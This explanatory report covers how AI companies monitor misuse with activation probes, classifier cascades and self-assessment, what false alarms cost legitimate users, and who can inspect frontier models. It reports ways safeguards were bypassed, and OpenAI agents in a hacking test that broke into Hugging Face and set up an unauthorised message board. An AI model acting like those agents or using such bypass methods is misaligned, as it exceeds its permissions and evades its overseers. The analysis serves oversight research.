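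This calculation treats the old rate as exactly known, although it rests on only 13 discoveries. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the chance to about 15%. With a single discovery, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the earliest system's 0.0187. If testers had kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, reaching four in 792,000 attempts, the chance would have fallen to about 1%, and the improvement would have been hard to dispute.

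The evidence is even weaker in the comparison with the cascade of text classifiers. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none 48% of the time. The data therefore give no good reason to think that adding the probe made the system harder to break. They are consistent with the system with the probe being about as robust as the cascade while using an eighth of the compute, which would be a good result in itself.

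The evidence is somewhat better for the change made before the probe was added, which was to judge prompt and reply together. The three systems that do this had eight vulnerabilities between them in 993,000 attempts. If they were no more robust than the earliest system, a share of the discoveries this low would occur about 4% of the time. This grouping of the systems was not planned in advance, so the 4% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

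Anthropic also changed the test for both cascades. It replaced four of the eight questions and showed testers the old ones, with the grading criteria, for practice. It also raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question and lowered them for attacks that worked on fewer. Practice should make testers more successful per attempt, while lower rewards for partial success might discourage them from submitting some attacks that would have counted. It is unclear which effect was larger. Discoveries also may not be independent, because a tester who finds one weakness may then find variations of it. That would make the uncertainty larger than the Poisson estimate.

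Cunningham and colleagues also cite discovery time as evidence. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest discovery in any of the other three systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the systems are equally strong. Vulnerabilities in the cascade of text classifiers took an average of 33 hours to find, slightly longer than the one in the final system.

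Testers in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, but none found an attack that made it answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. The same was true of the cascade of text classifiers, but experts outside the programme later broke that system on all of its questions, using automated tools and substantial effort. Failure to find such an attack in a bounty programme is therefore some evidence that amateurs and casual attackers will fail, but much weaker evidence that a determined expert will fail.

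Anthropic argues in its summary that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The comparison of probes with text classifiers used stored attacks, so it cannot test this claim. Attackers who adapt to a monitor can lower its detection rate, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

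During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let people bypass the safeguards, however good the classifier was. A cascade has to pass exchanges between models in the middle of a reply, so the software that does this needs testing as much as the probe does.

### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues tested a different kind of cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks. It has two thresholds on the probe's score, τ₁ and τ₂. The system accepts the prompt as harmless if the score is at or below τ₁, and treats it as an attack if the score is at or above τ₂. For scores in between, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompt.

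Suppose the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9. A question about how to kill a Python process scores 0.03 and passes without further checks. A request for working ransomware scores 0.97 and triggers the countermeasure immediately. A question about how a famous data breach worked might score 0.6, and only this one goes to Gemini.

Anthropic's cascade would also send the ransomware request to its classifier. This adds little computation if few exchanges score that high, and the classifier may correct a false alarm that the probe scored highly. Google's design has no such check on the highest scores. It also discards the probe's score once Gemini has classified the exchange, because Gemini, used in this way, returns a decision and not a score that the system could average with the probe's.

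When the cascade deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini, its weighted error was lower than that of either the probe or Gemini alone. The cascade can do better than Gemini alone because it avoids some of Gemini's errors in cases where the probe is confident and correct. For example, Gemini wrongly flagged 14.1% of the short hard negatives, compared with 6.7% for the probe. However, the error bars are wide, as Kramár and colleagues point out.

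They also report that a cascade can outperform Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. That figure is probably for a cascade that sends fewer than 8% of prompts to Gemini, since sending 8% of average-length prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all.

Both companies found that a large classifier needs to see only a small part of the traffic. The results don't show which design is better, because Google measured errors on prepared sets of prompts about hacking and did not score replies, while Anthropic measured live traffic and paid red-teaming on weapons topics.

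### When the model judges its own conversation

The model being monitored can also serve as a second stage. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it replies. The system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

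This takes little compute for much the same reason that a probe does. The model has just processed the conversation and still holds the intermediate results in memory, so it only has to process the new instruction and generate a few tokens. The method adds less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report. A linear probe takes far less compute, but its output is a single number with no explanation.

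On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier and exclude misuse that both models missed, so the true detection rate could be lower.

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, 20 times as many as the cascade's 500. Anthropic would struggle to justify blocking that many replies. It would also gain little from doing so, since 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment, used as a live block, reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic instead uses self-assessment to review conversations afterwards. Every night the system groups the flags by customer, and accounts with several serious flags in a day go to the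 safety team.

Grouping helps because misuse often happens on a large scale. A customer with 1,000 harmless conversations would collect about ten flags by chance, so 300 flags would stand out. 凤凰网 reports that in one investigation Anthropic traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single customer. Zhang and colleagues say that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

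Self-assessment may also be better at catching kinds of harm that its developers did not anticipate. A probe for weapons or cyberattacks learns one category from labelled examples. When Anthropic removed all fraud examples from the training data for self-assessment, the model still caught 80% to 90% or more of fraud cases, according to 凤凰网. Larger models also did much better than small ones, which suggests that the method relies on the model's general ability to understand a conversation.

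One objection to self-assessment is that the model judging the conversation is the same one the attacker has just dealt with. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt that persuaded the model to cooperate may also affect its verdict. A separate classifier is isolated from whatever persuaded the first model, even if it understands less. O'Shei doesn't test this concern, and self-assessment has already uncovered misuse, so it can work despite the problem. But the concern is a good reason to keep an independent classifier as well, and Anthropic describes self-assessment as an additional layer.

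A probe falls somewhere between the two. It depends on the guarded model's activations, so an attack that changes how the model processes a request may also change the probe's score. But the probe's weights are fixed and it does not follow instructions, so persuasion that might work on a model does not work on it. In Anthropic's cascade, the Haiku classifier does not depend on the guarded model's activations, but it checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates.

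### Which companies run probes

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini. That statement may not cover the cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham and colleagues write that Anthropic uses its cascade to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons, but their published traffic figures come from the shadow deployment.

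OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour by its own AI agents. Other developers may use probes without announcing it.

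## What false alarms cost legitimate users

Anthropic's cascade marked about one exchange in 2,000 for refusal. That sounds negligible even if every refusal was a mistake, but regular users have many exchanges. If a monitor wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless exchanges, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* exchanges is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per exchange, someone with 200 exchanges has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is much higher for people whose harmless questions resemble attacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini flagged 6.7% of short questions of this kind, known as hard negatives, so someone who asked 20 of them would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm.

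### Why false alarms fall on the same people

The formula gives every exchange the same risk, whoever sends it. Suppose instead that 1% of users work in security, and that a monitor flags 4% of their harmless exchanges but only 0.01% of everyone else's. If all users are equally active, the overall rate is still 0.05%. Over 200 harmless exchanges, a security worker would get an average of eight false alarms, while any other user would have a 2% chance of getting at least one.

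Monitors can also wrongly flag biologists, chemists and teachers who prepare lessons on poisons or pathogens. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged more harmless scientific requests than their text classifiers did. This difference didn't show up in ordinary conversations, where the probe and the classifiers had the same refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how large the difference was, and the second stage of the deployed cascade should remove some of these false alarms.

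A safeguard's effects can be concentrated in a small share of organisations. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic estimated that a restriction on help with developing advanced AI would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would affect roughly 30% of it, but they probably send more, which would lower the share. The estimate includes intended interventions as well as mistakes.

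One user can also get repeated false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user did not write can trigger them. That text stays in the conversation and may trigger the same check when the user tries again.

### What can happen after a flag

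If the operator only logs a flag, the user loses some privacy but no work. People who never trigger an alarm can lose privacy too. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators withheld confidential test prompts because of this policy. Under human review, a stranger may read the conversation, but the reviewer can also clear the user before anything worse happens. A warning takes only a moment to dismiss, but it may discourage someone from asking a legitimate follow-up question.

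When a conversation with Fable 5 is flagged, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic argues that this is far better than a refusal. That is probably true for most questions, but the weaker model helps least when the user chose Fable 5 because the task was hard.

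The user may also have to pay for the request that Fable 5 did not answer. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any reply. It does this in the categories of biology, AI development and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output), where it says its false positive rates are lowest. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at this stage, which implies that its cybersecurity classifiers have a higher false positive rate.

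Anthropic originally enforced Fable 5's restriction on AI development by weakening the model's answers without telling the user. Its methods could include changing the prompt and pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction. Fortune (2026) reports a backlash within hours of the release, after the policy was discovered in a 319-page document. A user who gets a secretly weakened answer may waste days on bad advice, and has no reason to report a false alarm. Anthropic soon replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced by Willison, a software developer, the company called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and explained that people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly and so cause very few false positives.

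A block leaves the user with no answer, or with part of one if the alarm comes midway through the response. Software that uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer interface gets no substitute answer unless its developer has set one up. Otherwise, the refusal comes back with a normal success code and a separate reason for stopping. A program that checks only the success code could mistake the refusal for a finished job.

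Clustering matters most when flags can lead to suspension. If an operator closed any account that collected three flags in 200 exchanges, the earlier example's operator would wrongly remove about one ordinary user in a million, but 99% of the security workers. A count of flags is therefore a good reason to review an account, but not to close it automatically. Anthropic's self-assessment system sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team, where a person can notice that the customer is a security firm.

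### The cybersecurity safeguards on Claude

Defenders and attackers do much of the same work, so many of the complaints about false alarms come from cybersecurity. Anthropic introduced six cybersecurity probes with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to help track different forms of misuse. These activation monitors check Claude's internal activity as it generates a response, according to *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026).

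Anthropic also said it might block suspicious traffic in real time. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports the company's warning that this would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". But in June, Anthropic still described Opus 4.6 as having no safeguards that block cybersecurity requests. The probes on that model seem to have tracked misuse without stopping replies.

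Blocking began on later models. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a refusal in April from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Helton had asked it to find interesting patterns in new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer does something like save a version of the code. Attackers can also use hooks to run malicious code, so the question was hard to classify automatically as innocent. A few days later, Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use security work, which can serve defence or attack. The approval excluded ransomware, but Helton reports that Claude then wrote some. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a safeguard can be both too strict and too lenient with the same user.

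Fable 5 came with much broader restrictions. Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct alarms, and a session can contain many exchanges, so it is not a false positive rate of 5%, as a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief assumed. If each session had 20 exchanges and alarms were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges. The practitioner's own tests are more informative, because they showed that terms defenders use constantly, such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, frequently caused the system to switch models.

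The safeguards became stricter after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities in real time. When access returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

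Anthropic had found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. So by Anthropic's own account, the new classifier made ordinary programming harder to block help that attackers could get elsewhere. It may still have been worth adding if it helped persuade the government to lift the controls.

### When a block is not a mistake

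Anthropic deliberately blocks some work that it knows is legitimate. For Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits. The classifiers should block these too, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
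- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but block a large fraction as a "safety margin".
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic describes any blocks here as likely false positives.

When Fable 5 refuses to help a penetration tester who has a signed contract, it turns away a legitimate user, but the classifier has worked as intended. A false positive rate measured against the categories the classifier is meant to block would not count that refusal. Users and the company can therefore agree on what happened but count different numbers of false alarms.

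The closest thing to an official figure for wrongly blocked work comes from biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If so, most of the earlier switches were on questions that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later, such as how to interpret a lab result. Professional work in virology, toxicology and drug development remained restricted.

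None of these complaints can be traced to a probe. Anthropic calls Fable 5's classifiers "separate AI systems", which suggests they read the text rather than Fable's activations. A probe could still select which exchanges they examine, as in the Sonnet 4.5 cascade, but the launch announcement does not mention one. The error message Helton received did not identify the detector. Of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude described here, only the six probes on Opus 4.6 are known to read activations.

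### Verified access

A monitor sees the conversation but usually cannot tell whether the person has permission to attack the system in question. Verified-access programmes add that information. An approved user shows who they are and what they do, and the company relaxes some safeguards in return. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | What applicants must show | Target review time |
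|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Background checks, stricter security, evidence of an established testing team or firm | Two weeks, currently longer |
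| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access does not meet | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Members also have to let Anthropic retain their data, with an exception for some organisations. They get access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic introduced as the same underlying model as Fable with some safeguards lifted.

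OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has a Blue and a Red tier. According to OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes a government ID. Blue reduces refusals on two of the GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, but users need Red for the same reduction on Astra. The stricter login rules protect these accounts from thieves, but an owner who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

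These requirements exclude many legitimate users. People on Anthropic's free plan cannot apply, and independent researchers cannot get Red Team Access, whatever their record. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. If a firm has neither, Anthropic asks for a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about the firm's services and recent evidence of its work, such as a client reference. A new firm or a consultant working alone would struggle to provide all of these. Approval at first covers only a firm's own systems, so a firm that tests clients' systems has to apply again for each service.

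An organisation's location and customers can also affect its access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for exclusion including the local legal environment, the risk that someone could compel an organisation to share its access, and work mainly for military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure login, reports that the company is tightening restrictions on high-risk jurisdictions. These rules may keep out some attackers, but they also exclude defenders who live in restricted places.

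The cybersecurity programme does not help biologists, but Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it gives verified life-sciences organisations access for internal research and development. A chemistry teacher would probably fit neither programme. Better classifiers would help such people more than an application form would. Anthropic is also starting to consider signals that an account is trustworthy, which could reduce false alarms without requiring an application.

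### Appeals by blocked users

Both companies warn approved users to expect some blocks even after verification. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said that the company expected to wrongly decline some eligible applicants, and offered a form for appeals and reports of mistaken blocks. Under the programme's current guidance, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

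Someone whose ordinary request triggers an alarm has less recourse. A Fable 5 user can edit the message, accept the weaker model's answer or send feedback, which Anthropic uses to narrow its safeguards. Feedback may spare later users the same false alarm, but the person who sends it has no guarantee of a decision on their own case.

OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company also removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue members, including people who had done nothing wrong, after finding a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply under the current rules, without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

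### When the costs are worth accepting

A rough calculation shows why a company might accept many false alarms. Suppose a safeguard causes a million of them in a year, and each costs the user $10 in lost time, for a total of $10 million. If the safeguard is meant to prevent an attack that would do $10 billion of damage, it pays for itself by lowering the probability of that attack by 0.1 percentage points. An attack with a biological weapon could do far more damage, in which case a smaller reduction would be enough.

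Anthropic makes an argument of this kind for its biology safeguards. It judges that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere, and points out that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic says the safety margin for cybersecurity also helps because a minor jailbreak may only unlock requests that were probably harmless anyway.

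The calculation depends on how much the safeguard lowers the probability of harm, and critics doubt that it lowers it much. *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, a reply to the safeguards on Opus 4.6, argues that preventing misuse is probably impossible and that attackers can use many other model providers. If they can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it at one company prevents almost nothing, however large the potential harm. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also concedes that vetting will not stop all misuse.

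The figure of $10 per alarm may also be far too low. If a block delays a defender who is trying to find and fix a vulnerability, attackers have longer to exploit it, so the safeguard can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Anthropic accepts the view that defenders gain more than attackers when people find vulnerabilities and disclose them responsibly. False alarms also cluster in a few professions, which therefore bear most of the burden of protecting everyone.

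The case for broad blocking is therefore strongest where a model offers dangerous help that attackers cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic believes this is true of some biology and of finding very complex vulnerabilities. The case is weakest for routine coding and debugging. An operator's tradeoff would be easier to judge if it had people review a sample of blocked requests in each subject and published the share that came from legitimate work.

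## Who can see inside frontier models today

A security firm that uses Claude can count how often the model refuses its questions, but it cannot test Anthropic's probes or train a better one, because Anthropic does not give customers the model's activations. Anthropic's staff can test and train probes. Government institutes and private evaluators see more than customers do, but in most documented cases they have seen only what the model writes.

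### What each kind of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three categories. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of internal signals. White-box access lets a person read and change the internals throughout the model. The table applies these categories to six things a person might be able to do.

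| Access | What it makes possible | Category in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Read outputs | Counting refusals, searching for jailbreaks | Black-box |
| Read token probabilities | Calculating how likely a given reply is | Grey-box |
| Read activations | Training and running a probe | Grey-box |
| Compute gradients | Finding the small changes to a prompt that would most alter the reply | White-box |
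| Fine-tune | Testing whether more training brings out a hidden ability | Grey-box with the tester's own data, white-box with the tester's own loss function |
| Copy the weights | All of the above, without supervision or a time limit | Not on their list, even under white-box |

Token probabilities help testers measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who collects 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of never seeing it. But if the tester already has the reply in mind and can read token probabilities, one pass through the model is enough to calculate how likely it is. If the reply has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05 in turn, the probability of the whole reply is the product, 0.0001.

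The scores a model gives to possible next tokens can reveal part of its design, which is one reason developers hesitate to share them. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version computes raw scores for about 128,000 tokens from a final list of 8,192 internal numbers. The scores can therefore vary in only 8,192 independent directions. Someone who collected more than 8,192 complete sets of scores could count those directions and learn the length of the internal list, known as the model's width. Commercial interfaces usually return scores for only the few most likely tokens, which makes this harder.

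Training a probe requires activations but not a copy of the weights. The developer could run the model on a tester's labelled exchanges and hand over the activations. It could also accept a finished probe, run it on its own servers and return only the scores. A linear probe for a layer with 4,096 numbers per token has only 4,097 numbers. Researchers call both arrangements structured access, because the tester works through an interface that the developer controls.

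Some tests require more than reading activations. Charnock and colleagues classify the ability to alter activations while the model runs as white-box access, so an outsider with grey-box access could not check whether the model uses what a probe detects. They also could not repeat Min and colleagues' test of an attacker who trains against the monitor, because that test needs a custom loss function.

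Writers disagree about what to call read-only access to activations. Charnock and colleagues' overview classes it as grey-box access, as does *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) for the defence think tank RUSI. Many others call it white-box, including *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, which is about probes. A company that promises an evaluator "grey-box access" may therefore mean only token probabilities.

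### Three levels for outside evaluators

Charnock and colleagues also propose three access levels for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to do the work.

- **AL1** gives black-box access for at least 20 business days, including to versions without safety training and to the model's written reasoning. The evaluator can switch the input and output classifiers off. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for minor updates and low-risk models.
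- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities and the responses of the safety classifiers. They suggest it for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.
- **AL3** adds full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function and direct access to the classifiers, for more than 20 business days. It suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results.

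AL2 is supposed to be the grey-box level, and the same paper's overview counts reading activations as grey-box, but AL2's list leaves out activations. An evaluator with AL2 access therefore could not train a probe. Evaluators who want to use probes should ask for activations explicitly.

The levels also differ in what evaluators learn about a company's monitors. At AL1, they learn how the filters are built and how well the company says they perform. They don't learn the thresholds until AL3, and those are needed to work out how many false alarms a probe raises in practice.

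### Developers and cloud hosts

A developer's staff have the deepest access and no fixed time limit, but individual employees can't necessarily open every model. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI said it had encrypted an internal model and withdrawn it from its own researchers.

Companies that host other developers' models, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, run the computers that produce the activations. According to the documentation for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, Amazon copies each supplier's software into accounts that Amazon operates and the supplier cannot enter. A host could in principle read activations unless encryption or other controls prevented it. Contracts probably forbid this in most cases, but the companies rarely publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how much access a host's staff could get.

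### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator that studies deception by AI models, had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week in September 2025. AISI also says its research partnership with Google DeepMind enables shared data access, but this might not include reading a model's activations.

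Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by the time of the new agreements, some on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, which show what a model can do when it does not refuse, but testing these versions is still black-box access.

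OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes details of how their safeguards work, known vulnerabilities, classifier scores and several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, according to Charnock and colleagues. No other outsiders are known to have come closer to examining the monitors on a closed model. The versions the institutes saw were probably text classifiers, since Anthropic was still testing its probe-based cascade in December 2025.

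### Private evaluators

Private evaluators depend on the access each developer offers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers choose when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them, and that capability evaluations lack common technical standards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the access developers gave before release in 2025. The table combines its findings with Charnock and colleagues' figure for Anthropic. Many of the institute's findings rest on the companies' own survey answers.

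| Developer and model | Deepest reported access | Longest reported access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters switched off | Three to five weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Version without safety training or filters | Not given |
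| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early version, through an interface | A week or less |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Every entry in the table is black-box access. GPT-5's evaluators also had less than the 20 business days (four weeks) included in AL1, and Sonnet 4.5's had far less, so neither group had full AL1 access.

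METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, was one of the evaluators that tested GPT-5. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in pilot risk assessments and says these companies have given it access to their models free of charge. It does not accept payment for the work. OpenAI also told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues count this statement as a minimal form of disclosure.

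Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model. They relied on public information, so they could have missed a confidential arrangement. Companies had previously offered some grey-box features, such as fine-tuning and token probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide all of AL2 now.

### Academics, customers and users of open models

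Business customers sometimes get grey-box features too, such as the fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4o that Microsoft has offered to its cloud customers. They do not get activations, so a customer of a closed model cannot train its own probe on that model, however many labelled examples it has. The customer could instead run the same conversations through an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and probe that model's activations. But running a second model loses most of the computational saving that makes probes attractive.

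Academics without a special agreement have much the same access as customers, and the research on probes reflects this. The studies of probes on Gemini and Claude came from the companies that built those models, while Tehabsim and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues, and Min and colleagues tested detectors on open models.

With open weights, a user can do everything in the first table, for as long as they like and without telling the developer. METR evaluated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in early 2025 without the company's involvement. The main limit is hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 gigabytes, more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, and the largest open models are many times bigger.

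Open models also lag behind closed ones, by four to eight months according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. Researchers can therefore develop monitoring methods on fairly recent models, but they cannot use open models to check a particular company's monitor, because a probe's weights and threshold are fitted to one model's activations.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

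In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the agents' behavior, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the investigators could examine.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received:

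- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the unedited reasoning that the agents wrote as they went;
- 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity classifiers off, to help them analyse the material.

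They could not query the internal model that accounted for most of the activity. OpenAI had withdrawn that model from its own researchers. They also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

The repeat visits let the investigators check for themselves that OpenAI had not left out much, at least on the message board. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

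OpenAI also limited what METR could investigate and publish. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that these questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had more than 100. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

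The investigators had a great deal of information but almost no access to the main model, by Charnock and colleagues' measures. Their two main sources of data were both text. With access to the model's activations, they could have rerun its transcripts through it and applied a probe for deception, since Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors work almost as well when applied to a conversation later. But someone would first have had to train and calibrate a probe for that model, which might have taken longer than six days.

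### What the law requires

The European Commission has the clearest legal right to look inside a frontier model. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

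This power has applied since 2 August 2026. The article does not mention activations. "Other technical means" could plausibly include them, but a provider might dispute a request for them. Only the Commission holds this power, so an evaluator such as METR could use it only if appointed by the Commission.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and test them against attack, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out more detailed expectations. Companies can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

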